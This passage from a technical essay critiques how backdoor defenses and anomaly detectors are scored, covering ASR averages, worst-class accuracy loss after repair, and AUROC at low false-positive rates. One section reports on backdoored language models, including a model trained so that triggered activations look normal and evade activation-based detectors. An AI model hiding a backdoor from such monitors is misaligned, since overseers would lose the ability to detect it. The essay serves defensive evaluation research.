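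NAD's ASR of 50 per cent on ImageNet-1K is itself probably an average of runs that each had an ASR of either zero or 100 per cent. NAD's accuracy there is 0.1 per cent, which is what a network would get by giving every image the same label, since there are 1,000 classes. Such a network has an ASR of 100 per cent if that label is the attacker's and zero otherwise. Other wrecked models in the same results have ASRs of 42.9 and 57.1 per cent, or three sevenths and four sevenths, as one would expect from seven runs that each ended at zero or 100.

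Each breakdown that Abad and colleagues print varies one factor and averages over the others. Their results by trigger, for example, average over architectures and poisoning rates, so even the 93.8 per cent is a mean. These averages can hide large differences. On CIFAR-100, Metasift's ASR was 8.3 per cent at the lowest poisoning rate and 68.3 per cent at the highest, and its mean over the four rates, 36.7 per cent, is far from both. Trap and Replace left an ASR of about 7 per cent on DenseNet-121 and about 51 per cent on the transformer ViT-B/16. Because no breakdown varies trigger, architecture and rate together, a reader cannot find the worst combination of the three.

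They also propose a measure of consistency, the average distance between a defense's ASR on each dataset and its mean ASR over the datasets. This measure has the same weakness as any figure based on ASR alone. I-BAU ranks among the most consistent defenses, partly because it ruins the ImageNet-1K models. PDB also ranks among them, although it failed completely on ImageNet-1K.

### The lowest rating beside the mean

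Keenan and colleagues report a DER for each of their 25 combinations of attack and dataset, so the lowest rating can be compared with the mean. Their method makes many small changes to a model's weights and checks whether the loss on a new input rises and falls with the loss on trusted inputs. The last three rows are versions of this method that use different measures of agreement.

| Defense | Mean DER | Lowest DER | Where it was lowest |
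|---|---|---|---|
| ABL | 0.669 | 0.020 | WaNet on GTSRB |
| ANP | 0.800 | 0.487 | BPP on Tiny ImageNet |
| STRIP | 0.833 | 0.500 | WaNet on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB |
| Mean correlation | 0.890 | 0.500 | BPP on Tiny ImageNet |
| Correlation by class | 0.910 | 0.500 | BPP on Tiny ImageNet |
| Concordance by class | 0.928 | 0.765 | BPP on Tiny ImageNet |

For the methods that flag individual inputs, these ratings use the threshold with the highest DER. Flagging nothing scores 0.500, so a rating of 0.500 means that no threshold did better than that. STRIP, the best of the seven rivals on average, was therefore no help against WaNet on two datasets. All seven rivals scored 0.5 or lower at least once.

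The means in the last two rows differ by only 0.018, but one version failed outright against BPP on Tiny ImageNet, while the other still gave some protection. Here the worst case strengthens the paper's claim, at least for the version with the highest mean.

### Detectors with the same average

Keenan and colleagues found similar contrasts in language models when they compared their method with four detectors that look for unusual internal activations. On a two-billion-parameter Gemma model that had fully learned a simple backdoor triggered by a fixed tag, all four detectors had AUROCs between 0.94 and 0.97, so they would have looked about equally good if the test had included only that trigger. On a backdoor triggered when a biography implies the user is a software engineer, their AUROCs ranged from 0.45 to 0.76. The detector that tries to reconstruct activations with an autoencoder fell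 from 0.956 to 0.454. It scored 0.365 on a third model, whose training had penalised any visible difference between triggered and ordinary activations, which means it tended to rate triggered inputs as more normal than clean ones. Keenan and colleagues' method scored at least 0.98 on all three.

Johnston and colleagues report AUROC separately for each task on which they trained "quirky" models, which follow a faulty rule when certain names appear. The table shows four of their detectors, three on the model Mistral 7B and one on Llama 3.1 8B. Each measures how isolated a new case is from the trusted examples, using either the model's activations, the estimated effect of its attention heads on the answer (attribution), or how easily changes inside the model would mislead a simple classifier that predicts its answers (probe).

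| Task | Mistral, activations | Mistral, attribution | Mistral, probe | Llama, activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (mean of four or five tasks) | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Which hemisphere a city is in | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.58 |
| Population of a city | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.58 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.51 | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.56 |
| Science questions (SciQ) | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
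| Sentiment of a text | 0.66 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.49 |
| Average over all tasks | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.76 |

The three Mistral detectors have the same average, so it gives no basis for choosing among them, but their results differ widely by task. On the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, the first does no better than chance and the second is nearly perfect. On sentiment, the first does somewhat better than chance and the other two do worse than chance.

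The Llama detector averaged 0.76, but it scored at least 0.91 on every arithmetic task and at most 0.58 on every other task. Half the tasks are arithmetic, so arithmetic gets half the weight in the average. If arithmetic were weighted as one of six task families, the average would be 0.62.

Some of the low scores do not reflect detector failures, because Llama had not learned to behave differently for the two groups of names on the hemisphere, science and sentence tasks, which left no anomaly to detect. Johnston and colleagues write that they excluded such combinations, but their published averages equal the mean over all the tasks in the table. Without those three tasks, the Llama detector's average rises from 0.76 to 0.84. The science task also had an unintended shift, with nearly all the trusted examples having the answer "true" and nearly all the test examples "false". The low scores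 on population and sentiment are still detector failures, since Llama had learned the faulty rule on both.

### Faults in a simulated lander

In reinforcement learning, where a program learns to act by trial and error, the anomalies are often equipment faults, and a weighted mean is a sensible goal. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) trained a program to land a simulated spacecraft and tested eight detectors on nine kinds of fault. Each detector was fitted on 30 normal flights and scored on 20 flights with each kind of fault, with the fault starting a third of the way through the flight.

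They compared each score after the fault began with a score from the same point in a normal flight. Otherwise, a detector whose scores rise towards the end of every flight would appear to detect faults well. One detector, based on how quickly similar flight paths diverge, had this problem. Its average AUROC was 0.901 without the time matching and 0.539 with it.

The detector with the best average, PEDM, predicts the craft's next state from its current state and the program's command, then measures the error. The runner-up computes simple statistics over a moving window of the flight. Mittag and colleagues give separate results for both detectors on four faults, and we can calculate each detector's mean on the other five from its average.

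| Fault | PEDM | Window statistics |
|---|---|---|
| Observations arrive late | 0.70 | 0.53 |
| Every movement is too large | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Movements are too large only when the main engine fires | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| Movements gradually become too large | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| Mean of the other five | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Mean of all nine | 0.87 | 0.84 |

PEDM leads because it does better on the four listed faults. The window statistics do slightly better on the other five, which include sensor noise, sensor dropout and a stuck engine control. If the four listed faults made up less than about a sixth of faults in practice, the window statistics would have the higher weighted mean. An equal-weight average gives those four a weight of four ninths, which is their share of the benchmark and is unrelated to how often they occur on any real spacecraft.

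PEDM, the overall winner, also does badly on the fault that appears only when the main engine fires. Its AUROC of 0.64 on that fault was the best of all eight detectors, but at its preset threshold it raised no alarm before the end of any of the 20 flights.

A weak average can also hide a strength. Mahalanobis distance, a classical measure of how far a reading lies from the normal range, averages 0.65 and ranks sixth. It scored 0.98 when the readings jumped to a new range and 0.89 on the stuck engine control, but its mean on the other seven faults was only about 0.57. CUSUM, which adds up small deviations over time, averages 0.495, about the same as guessing. Yet on one fault it had a false-positive rate of only 12.7 per cent at a true-positive rate of 95 per cent, and any ROC curve through that point has an area of at least 0.83 under it. An engineer worried about that fault would be wrong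 to discard CUSUM because of its average.

The average depends as much on how severe the testers make each fault as on which faults they include. When Mittag and colleagues reduced the excess movement to an eighth of its original severity, PEDM's AUROC on that fault fell from 0.93 to 0.61. That change alone would lower its average from 0.874 to 0.839. All these numbers come from one simulated craft and one trained program, so they are better for illustrating the problem than for ranking the detectors.

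### Is the maximum a fair figure?

Reporting the maximum attack success rate (ASR) also has a problem, because the highest result is partly due to chance. When Abad and colleagues repeated one BadNets experiment ten times for each defense, clean accuracy was steady for most defenses, but ASR varied widely for more than half.

Suppose a defense's true ASR is 10 per cent against every attack, and measured results are normally distributed around that figure with a standard deviation of 5 points. With one run per attack, the expected maximum is about 16 per cent over five attacks, 18 over ten and 19 over twenty, so testing more attacks makes the same defense look worse. Averaging five runs of each attack before taking the maximum lowers the figure for ten attacks to about 13 per cent. Alternatively, the tester can identify the worst attack in one set of runs and measure it again in a fresh set,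 which removes the bias from that attack's ASR.

A benchmark can average over repeated runs of each attack and still take the maximum over attacks, as long as chance decides how each run turns out. Averaging over runs is less safe when the attacker trains the model, because the attacker can produce several backdoored copies, run a public defense on each and release the one that survives.

The maximum also cannot fall when a tester adds an attack. Authors who try twenty attacks and report a worst ASR of 30 per cent may have a better defense than authors who try three and report 5 per cent. Ranking papers by their published maxima would therefore favor those that test fewer attacks. Authors can lower the mean, however, by adding attacks that their defense already stops.

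A maximum doesn't show how many attacks get through. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026), which proposes a defense called HARVEY, has a "Worst Case" row in its results. In three of its test settings, HARVEY's worst ASR is below 2 per cent. The worst ASR of a rival, D-ST, is above 97 per cent in all three, though in at least one of them it failed specifically against the Blended attack. Another rival, ABL, has worst cases of 10, 56 and nearly 100 per cent, so the maximum also depends on the setting. A tail average, taken over the worst few attacks, is steadier than the maximum and helps distinguish a defense that fails against one attack from a defense that fails against many.

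Two papers are best compared on their per-attack results, using only the attacks that both ran on the same dataset and architecture and at the same poisoning rate. Both the maximum and the mean success rates over those attacks are comparable. An attack that only one paper tried can still show that a defense fails. If it succeeds 95 per cent of the time despite the defense, and repeated runs confirm this, no further testing will make that attack safe to ignore. A worst case of 2 per cent is weaker evidence, because it covers only the attacks tested and could be higher once someone tries another.

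## What damage does a repair do that overall accuracy does not show?

Clean accuracy is also an average over classes, so it can rise even when accuracy on one class falls sharply. In *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation* (September 2026), Baogang Song and colleagues applied D3, which pushes a network's weights away from their backdoored values, to a CIFAR-100 network with the Input-Aware backdoor. The repair did very well on the usual measures, cutting ASR to 0.05 per cent and raising overall clean accuracy by 0.72 points. But in each of three runs, the worst-hit class lost between 24 and 26 points of accuracy.

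### Dilution and cancellation

Let $R_c$ be the change in accuracy on class $c$. If all $C$ classes have the same number of test images, the change in overall accuracy is

$$\Delta A = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C} R_c$$

If a repair lowers accuracy by $\delta$ points on one of $C$ equally sized classes and leaves the others unchanged, overall accuracy falls by only $\delta/C$ points. A 25-point loss in one class therefore lowers overall accuracy by 2.5 points on CIFAR-10 but only 0.25 points on CIFAR-100. If another class gains 25 points, overall accuracy does not change.

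Both effects appear in the D3 example. The 20 worst-hit classes lost 11.1 points on average, enough to lower overall accuracy by 2.2 points. Overall accuracy rose by 0.72 points, so the other 80 classes must have gained about 3.7 points on average. Part of that gain may be the catching-up that Xu and colleagues documented in weakly trained networks, because the Input-Aware network started at 63.6 per cent, the lowest accuracy of the three CIFAR-100 networks.

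Giving every class equal weight can still hide damage to a single class. GTSRB has many more test images of some road signs than of others, so Song and colleagues also calculated the plain mean of its class accuracies. When they used the I-BAU repair against the Input-Aware attack, that mean rose by 0.14 points, while accuracy on one kind of sign fell by about 25 points.

### Two measures of class-wise loss

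Song and colleagues define the loss on a class as the drop in its accuracy, or zero if its accuracy rose:

$$D_c = \max(0,\; A_c^{\text{before}} - A_c^{\text{after}})$$

The worst-class loss, $D_{\max}$, is the largest of these. To tell whether the damage stops at one class, they add a tail average, using a formula that financial analysts call conditional value at risk:

$$T_p = \min_{t}\left\{\, t + \frac{\sum_{c}\max(0,\; D_c - t)}{p\,C} \right\}$$

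Here $p$ is the share of classes in the tail, and the cut-off $t$ takes whatever value makes the result smallest. With $p = 0.2$, this is the mean loss over the worst 20 per cent of classes. On CIFAR-10 that means two classes. When Song and colleagues used ANP, a pruning method, against BadNets, the two largest losses were 15.53 and 2.03 points. Setting $t = 2.03$ gives

$$2.03 + \tfrac{1}{2}(15.53 - 2.03) = 8.78$$

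which is the mean of the two losses. A higher $t$ gives a larger result (12.8 at $t = 10$), and no lower one gives a smaller result. The minimisation is only needed when the tail is not a whole number of classes. A fifth of GTSRB's 43 classes is 8.6, so the formula counts the eight worst in full and gives the ninth a weight of 0.6.

On the same backdoored network, NAD had a worst-class loss of 18.0 points and a tail average of 16.9. It did heavy damage to its two worst classes, whereas almost all of ANP's damage was in one class.

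### What the experiments found

Song and colleagues trained one backdoored network for each combination of three datasets (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and GTSRB) and three attacks (BadNets, WaNet and Input-Aware). For each combination, they started every repair from the same network. They tested fine-tuning, fine-pruning, NAD, ANP, I-BAU and D3, running each three times with a different random 5 per cent of the training data as trusted clean examples.

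Each run produced several candidate networks, for example with different amounts of pruning. The researchers discarded those with an ASR above 10 per cent and kept the one with the highest overall clean accuracy. They looked at individual classes only after making this selection. The losses below therefore come from repairs that would have ranked best in a conventional evaluation. Fine-tuning and NAD never met the ASR limit against Input-Aware, so 48 of the 54 combinations remained.

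| Dataset and attack | Repair | Overall change (points) | Tail average loss | Worst-class loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, BadNets | ANP | −1.91 | 12.43 | 52.00 |
| CIFAR-100, BadNets | Fine-tuning | −0.58 | 7.05 | 13.67 |
| CIFAR-100, WaNet | ANP | +2.20 | 4.32 | 16.67 |
| CIFAR-100, Input-Aware | Fine-pruning | +5.17 | 3.60 | 9.67 |
| CIFAR-10, WaNet | D3 | +0.01 | 2.43 | 2.90 |
| GTSRB, BadNets | I-BAU | −1.01 | 10.95 | 29.44 |

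In the first row, the 52-point loss accounts for only 0.52 points of the overall drop.

The size of the damage depends heavily on the network design. Against BadNets on CIFAR-100, D3 had a tail average of 18.2 points on ResNet18 and 4.6 on VGG19-BN. Changing the attacker's target class usually made less difference.

### Is the target class the victim?

Song and colleagues found that in 36 of the 48 combinations, the attacker's target class was not the worst-hit class in any run. Researchers had reason to suspect that class, because *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks using Activation-Guided Model Editing* (2024) warns that a method for unlearning a backdoor may also unlearn the target class, and adds an optional step to restore it.

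That count should be compared with chance, though, because any given class out of 43 or 100 will seldom be the worst hit. On CIFAR-10, an arbitrary class would be the worst hit about one time in ten, but the target was the worst hit in 17 of 46 runs. Nine of those runs used ANP. Across the two CIFAR datasets, the target was the worst-hit class every time in five combinations, including the one with the 52-point loss, and all five used ANP. This is probably because some of the neurons ANP removes also help to recognise the target class. ANP stops after pruning, while fine-pruning then retrains the network, which gives it a chance to recover. The target class that lost 52 points under ANP lost 3.3 points under fine-pruning.

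Different repairs also tend to damage different classes. For each pair of repairs, Song and colleagues compared the worst-hit 20 per cent of classes, dividing the number of classes on both lists by the number on at least one. The median overlap was 0.22, ranging from 0.04 to 0.75. Two random lists of 20 classes out of 100 would overlap by about 0.11, so the repairs agree somewhat, but not enough to draw up a standard list of vulnerable classes to check. The repairs may differ less than these figures suggest. If two runs of the same repair also overlapped by only 0.22, the disagreement would be mostly noise.

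### How large a loss would chance produce?

CIFAR-100 has 100 test images per class, so one image changes class accuracy by one percentage point. Retraining a network changes its answers on some images even when the method stays the same. Pham, Qian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems and Opportunities in Training Deep Learning Software Systems*, trained a network on CIFAR-100 16 times with identical data, settings and random seeds. The runs differed only in small details of how the software and hardware carried out the calculations. Overall accuracy ranged from 77.3 to 80.2 per cent, but accuracy on the 21 camels in their test set ranged from 38.1 to 90.5 per cent.

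To estimate the noise with 100 images, let $f$ be the share of a class's images that one network gets right and the other gets wrong. If these differences are equally likely to go either way, the change in class accuracy has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{f/100}$$

Two sets of experiments give a rough value for $f$. Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Randomness in Neural Network Training*, trained ResNet18 on CIFAR-100 ten times and found a standard deviation in overall accuracy of about 0.25 points. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, showed that fully trained CIFAR-10 networks make nearly independent errors on different images. The variance of overall accuracy is then

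$$\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\varepsilon_i(1-\varepsilon_i)$$

where $\varepsilon_i$ is the share of training runs that get image $i$ wrong. If the same holds on CIFAR-100, a standard deviation of 0.25 points over 10,000 images means that $\varepsilon_i(1-\varepsilon_i)$ averages 0.0625. Two runs disagree about an image with probability $2\varepsilon_i(1-\varepsilon_i)$, so $f$ is about 12.5 per cent.

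The other value comes from *Scaling Laws in the Tiny Regime* (Alnemari, Qureshi and Begrazadah, 2026), for a very small network that reaches only 42 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-100. Of the images that at least one of two training runs got wrong, 70 per cent were wrong in both, which makes $f$ about 20 per cent.

These values give standard deviations of 3.5 and 4.5 points for a single class. Taking the maximum inflates the worst-class loss, as it does a worst-case ASR. The largest of 100 normally distributed values averages 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so a repair that did no real damage would still show an average worst-class loss of about 9 or 11 points, respectively. One time in twenty, the loss would exceed about 12 or 15 points.

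*De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) demonstrated the same upward bias in common measures of how unequally a model treats different groups of people. Resampling the test data in the usual way does not remove this bias. Averaging the worst-class losses of three runs, as Song and colleagues do, does not remove it either, because each of the three is already a maximum. Averaging each class's loss over the runs first, as with ASR, and then taking the maximum would help only partly, because all three runs start from the same network. If that network happened to do unusually well on one class's test images, that class will tend to show a loss in every run.

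The next table gives the worst class's loss of accuracy on CIFAR-100 minus the overall loss, because overall accuracy already shows a drop shared by every class. If overall accuracy fell by 2 points and the worst class lost 20, the entry is 18.

| Repair | BadNets | WaNet | Input-Aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 13 | 11 | – |
| Fine-pruning | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| NAD | 21 | 16 | – |
| ANP | 50 | 19 | 12 |
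| I-BAU | 24 | 23 | 29 |
| D3 | 22 | 19 | 26 |

Chance could explain fine-tuning's losses and ANP's loss against Input-Aware. Fine-pruning's losses and NAD's loss against WaNet are borderline. On these estimates, all the losses for I-BAU and D3, including the D3 case that opened this section, are larger than chance would plausibly produce. The tail averages fit this pattern. If 100 changes were purely random, the worst 20 would average 5 to 6 points below the mean. Fine-tuning's worst 20 average about that far below its overall change, while those of I-BAU and D3 average 10 to 15 points below theirs.

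Some classes are noisier than others, so a harsher estimate is possible. In Zhuang and colleagues' ResNet18 experiments, accuracy on the noisiest class had a standard deviation of nearly 6 points, 23 times that of overall accuracy. If every class were that noisy, chance alone would produce a worst-class loss above 27 points one time in twenty, and only two entries in the table, ANP against BadNets and I-BAU against Input-Aware, would clearly stand out. This estimate is probably too strict, because Zhuang and colleagues trained each network from scratch, while a repair starts from an existing one.

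ANP's damage to the target class is easier to establish. That class could have been named in advance, so its loss is much stronger evidence than an equal loss in a class picked for having the largest of 100 differences. Against WaNet, the target class lost 16.7 points while the network improved by 2.2 points overall. On the main estimates, that loss is more than four standard deviations from the average change.

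CIFAR-10 has 1,000 test images per class and only ten classes, so small per-class losses are less likely to be noise there. Even if every class were as noisy as the noisiest one, chance would rarely produce a worst-class loss above about 2.5 points. I-BAU's worst-class losses were between 8 and 12 points against the three attacks, while overall accuracy fell by 1 to 2 points. At least some repairs therefore do uneven damage, but much of the unevenness that Song and colleagues report for the gentler repairs could be noise.

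### The missing control

Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) studied the same question for pruning in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* They trained 30 networks at each level of pruning and tested whether each class's accuracy had changed by more or less than the overall average. With 90 per cent of the weights removed, 637 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes showed a statistically significant difference. When they instead stored the weights at lower precision, an almost harmless change, 58 classes did, close to the 50 or so expected by chance at their 5 per cent significance level. That near-chance result makes the figure of 637 believable.

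The equivalent for backdoors would be to train perhaps 30 backdoored networks from different seeds, repair each, and apply the same test. Comparing the unrepaired networks with one another would show how large a worst-class loss arises without repair. Applying the repair to matching networks that were never poisoned would separate the damage caused by removing a backdoor from the damage caused by retraining on a small dataset.

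Without any new training, a tester can find the worst-hit class using half of the test images and then measure its drop in accuracy on the other half. Jordan used such a split to examine lucky training runs on CIFAR-10 and found that the best quarter on one half of the test set were only 0.02 points better than average on the other. If D3's worst class still lost about 25 points on the second half, that would show that the damage to that particular network was real. Finding out whether D3 tends to cause such damage in other networks would still take the repeated training.

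## What does a high AUROC say about performance at a low false positive rate?

A detector with an AUROC of 0.95 catches half of the triggered inputs at a false positive rate of 1 per cent if the scores of clean and triggered inputs follow normal distributions with equal variance. With other distributions and the same AUROC, it may catch almost none of them or nearly all.

### Two distributions and a criterion

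In 1860 Gustav Fechner proposed that the same weight feels slightly different each time a person lifts it, because of random noise in the nervous system. Someone comparing 20 grams with 18 will therefore sometimes judge the lighter weight to be heavier, even when they aren't guessing. *Signal Detection Theory* (Wixted, 2026) traces the modern theory to this idea.

Engineers later faced the same problem with radar and other electronic signals. In *The theory of signal detectability*, Peterson, Birdsall and Fox (1954) asked how an observer receiving a varying voltage should decide whether it is noise alone or noise plus a signal. Peterson and Birdsall worked in the Electronic Defense Group at the University of Michigan, where psychologists soon took up their mathematics (Acoustics Today, 2021). In *A decision-making theory of visual detection*, Tanner and Swets (1954) applied it to people looking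 for a light against a uniform background. A 1966 textbook by Green and Swets became the classic account.

In the standard version of the theory, each case produces one number, the strength of the evidence. The numbers for negative cases follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu_n$, and those for positive cases follow another with a higher mean, $\mu_p$, and the same standard deviation, $\sigma$. The sensitivity index is the distance between the two means in standard deviations:

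$$d' = \frac{\mu_p - \mu_n}{\sigma}$$

The observer answers "yes" when the number exceeds a criterion, which for a detector is the threshold. Moving the criterion changes both error rates but not $d'$.

Wixted illustrates this with two people who study some faces and then try to pick them out from a mixture of old and new ones. The first recognises 84 per cent of the old faces and wrongly claims to know 16 per cent of the new ones. The second recognises 98 per cent and wrongly claims 50 per cent. The first gets 84 per cent of all answers right and the second 74 per cent, so the first seems to have the better memory. To check, let $\Phi(x)$ be the share of a normal distribution that lies below a point $x$ standard deviations above its mean, and $\Phi^{-1}$ its inverse. Then

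$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(\text{TPR}) - \Phi^{-1}(\text{FPR})$$

which is about 2 for both people. The second is simply readier to say yes.

The formula gives a $d'$ of 2.85, 2.93 and 2.90 at the three operating points of the invented detector in the first section. These values are nearly equal, as they should be for one detector at three thresholds.

### From AUROC to a detection rate

Measure the scores so that those of clean inputs have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The scores of triggered inputs then have a mean of $d'$ and the same standard deviation. The difference between a random triggered score and a random clean one follows a normal distribution with mean $d'$ and variance 2. AUROC is the chance that this difference is positive:

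$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d'}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

In some psychology experiments, a person sees two stimuli and has to say which contains the signal. Landy proves in *Signal Detection Theory* that the share of correct choices equals the area under the ROC curve.

To hold the FPR at $\alpha$, the user must set the threshold $z = \Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)$ standard deviations above the clean mean. A triggered input exceeds that threshold with probability

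$$\text{TPR} = \Phi(d' - z)$$

An AUROC of 0.95 corresponds to a $d'$ of 2.33. The $z$ for an FPR of 1 per cent is also 2.33, so the threshold falls at the middle of the triggered inputs' scores and the detector misses half of those inputs. The table gives the TPR for this and three other AUROCs.

| AUROC | $d'$ | TPR at 5% FPR | TPR at 1% FPR | TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 1.81 | 57% | 30% | 10% |
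| 0.95 | 2.33 | 75% | 50% | 22% |
| 0.99 | 3.29 | 95% | 83% | 58% |
| 0.999 | 4.37 | 99.7% | 98% | 90% |

AUROC averages the TPR over all FPRs from 0 to 100 per cent. FPRs up to 1 per cent make up only a hundredth of that range, so the TPR there has little effect on the AUROC.

### The same area with different spreads

The two sets of scores need not have the same spread. Let the triggered scores have a standard deviation $s$ times that of the clean ones, and a mean $m$ clean standard deviations above the clean mean. The formulas become

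$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{1+s^2}}\right), \qquad \text{TPR} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{m - z}{s}\right)$$

The next table keeps AUROC at 0.95 and changes only the spread, with $m$ adjusted to match.

| Spread of triggered scores ($s$) | TPR at 20% FPR | TPR at 5% FPR | TPR at 1% FPR | TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 98% | 65% | 16% | 0.6% |
| 1 | 93% | 75% | 50% | 22% |
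| 2 | 92% | 85% | 75% | 62% |

The ROC curves for the narrow and wide spreads cross at an FPR of about 11 per cent. The wide detector does much better below that rate, but the narrow detector does slightly better over the longer range above it, so the areas under the two curves are equal.

Ranking detectors by AUROC can therefore lead to the wrong choice for use at a low FPR. At an FPR of 1 per cent, a detector with an AUROC of 0.97 and a spread of 0.5 catches 33 per cent of triggered inputs, while one with an AUROC of 0.93 and a spread of 2 catches 69 per cent. The AUROC ranking holds at every FPR only if one detector's ROC curve never falls below the other's, as happens when both have equal spreads.

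Without any assumption about the shape of the scores, a high AUROC guarantees surprisingly little. Suppose the TPR at an FPR of $\alpha$ is $t$. At every lower FPR the detector misses at least a share $1-t$, so the area above the curve is at least $\alpha(1-t)$. Since that area is $1-\text{AUROC}$,

$$t \ge 1 - \frac{1-\text{AUROC}}{\alpha}$$

An AUROC of 0.999 guarantees a TPR of at least 90 per cent at an FPR of 1 per cent, but no minimum TPR at an FPR of 0.1 per cent. An AUROC of 0.95 guarantees no minimum TPR at any FPR of 5 per cent or less.

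A mixture of attacks can also produce an AUROC of 0.95. Suppose a detector scores 90 per cent of triggered inputs above every clean one and can't tell the other 10 per cent from clean inputs. Its AUROC is $0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.95$, and it catches about 90 per cent of triggered inputs however low the FPR is. If the other 10 per cent all come from one attack, the detector misses nearly all of that attack's inputs at a low FPR.

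In real data, the two distributions often have unequal spreads, so Wixted considers AUROC a more robust measure of discriminability than $d'$ in applied work. That is a fair defence of AUROC as a measure of how well a detector separates two groups in general. A tester can check the spreads by converting both rates with $\Phi^{-1}$ and plotting the true positive rate against the false positive rate. If both distributions are normal, the points lie on a straight line, and Landy shows that its slope is the clean standard deviation divided by the triggered one. A slope below 1 means the triggered scores are more spread out, which helps detection at low FPRs.

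### When almost every input is clean

How low the FPR has to be depends partly on the base rate. Suppose a service receives a million inputs, of which one in 10,000 contains a trigger. There are then 100 triggered inputs and 999,900 clean ones. At an FPR of 1 per cent, the detector raises about 10,000 false alarms, so even if it catches all 100 triggered inputs, only 1 per cent of its alarms are real. In general, with base rate $\pi$, the share of real alarms is

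$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi\,\text{TPR}}{\pi\,\text{TPR} + (1-\pi)\,\text{FPR}}$$

The equal-spread detector with an AUROC of 0.95 does worse than this, because it doesn't catch all 100:

| FPR | Triggered inputs caught, of 100 | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50 | 9,999 | 0.5% |
| 0.1% | 22 | 1,000 | 2.2% |
| 0.01% | 8 | 100 | 7.6% |

Tightening the threshold makes each alarm more likely to be real, but the detector soon catches almost no triggered inputs. It would need an FPR of about 0.005 per cent to catch half the triggered inputs and have half its alarms be real. If the scores of clean and triggered inputs have equal spreads, that requires an AUROC of 0.997.

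*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) makes this argument about software that looks for break-ins in computer logs. Its example is a site with a few dozen machines that produce a million log records a day. Two attempted intrusions a day each leave traces in ten records, so 20 records in a million are suspicious. Even if the software caught all 20, it would need an FPR of 0.001 per cent for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At that FPR, catching 70 per cent of them would lower the share of real alarms only to 58 per cent. At an FPR of 0.1 per cent, the share would be about 2 per cent even with perfect detection. Axelsson concludes that the false alarm rate limits the usefulness of such software much more than the detection rate does.

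That conclusion assumes that a person has to deal with each alarm and will start ignoring them if most are false. Axelsson based the assumption that people ignore such alarms on studies of plant control rooms, since nobody had tested it in computer security. But a person need not be the first to respond to an alarm. *Evaluating Anomaly Detectors for Simulated Highly Imbalanced Industrial Classification Problems* (Wheat, v. Mohrenschildt and Habibi, 2026) describes production lines where an automatic screen passes suspicious items to a slower and more accurate inspection. In the example above, a screen with an FPR of 1 per cent would cut a million inputs to about 10,000. That reduction may be useful if it is practical to run the second check on that many inputs. However, the screen would miss half of the triggered inputs, and those would never reach the second check.

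Signal detection theory gives a rule for setting the threshold when the costs are known. Let $C_F$ be the cost of a false alarm and $C_M$ the cost of a miss, each measured against a correct decision. Landy shows that the observer should flag a case when its score is at least $\beta$ times as likely to come from a positive case as from a negative one, where

$$\beta = \frac{1-\pi}{\pi} \times \frac{C_F}{C_M}$$

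With equal spreads, the threshold is then $d'/2 + (\ln \beta)/d'$ standard deviations above the clean mean. For the detector with an AUROC of 0.95 and a base rate of one in 10,000, the best operating point depends on the cost of a miss as follows:

| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Best FPR | TPR there |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.08% | 21% |
| 1,000 | 1.6% | 57% |
| 10,000 | 12% | 88% |

A very low FPR isn't always the right target. A defender for whom one missed trigger is as bad as 10,000 false alarms should accept an FPR of 12 per cent. Defenders often have to guess how harmful each kind of error is and what the base rate is, especially when an attacker decides how often to attack. Medical statisticians deal with uncertainty about harms by plotting a test's net benefit over a range of assumptions about them, which they call a decision curve.

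### False alarms from a surveillance camera

Rashidi (2026), in *Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability*, converted AUROC into false alarms for detectors of unusual events in surveillance video. The detectors use ready-made image networks to compare each frame with normal footage and flag frames that look different. Rashidi tested four networks on every pairing of four video datasets, with normal footage from one dataset and test footage from the same one or another, for 64 combinations. At the threshold that catches 90 per cent of anomalous frames, the median was 31,931 false alarms an hour. Rashidi assumed ten frames a second, or 36,000 an hour, so the median combination flagged 89 per cent of normal frames.

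The audit's median false alarm count is high mostly because many of the detectors did no better than chance. In 48 of the combinations, the normal footage and the test footage came from different datasets, and the AUROC averaged 0.499. Flagging 90 per cent of frames at random would catch 90 per cent of the anomalies and produce 32,400 false alarms an hour, slightly more than the audit's median. In the 16 combinations that used one dataset for both, the AUROC averaged 0.704 and the median was 26,406 false alarms an hour. The equal-spread formula predicts about 25,000 for that AUROC, so in these combinations the alarm count is roughly what the AUROC implies.

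Rashidi extends the warning to AUROCs of up to 0.9. The audit doesn't report alarm counts for its best combinations separately, but the formula gives about 10,700 alarms an hour at an AUROC of 0.9 and 5,300 at 0.95. These are counts of frames, and a practical system would merge neighbouring frames into one alarm, so an operator would face fewer interruptions. The audit's stronger finding is that performance transfers poorly between cameras. DINOv2, the network with the best AUROC on its own datasets, averaged 0.725 there and only 0.490 on the others.

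### Scoring only the useful thresholds

The simplest remedy is to fix the FPR in advance and report the TPR at that rate. This is a standard measure in research on membership inference attacks, which try to tell whether a particular record was in a model's training data. A positive case is a record that was in the training data. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) argued in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* that accuracy and AUROC had misled the field.

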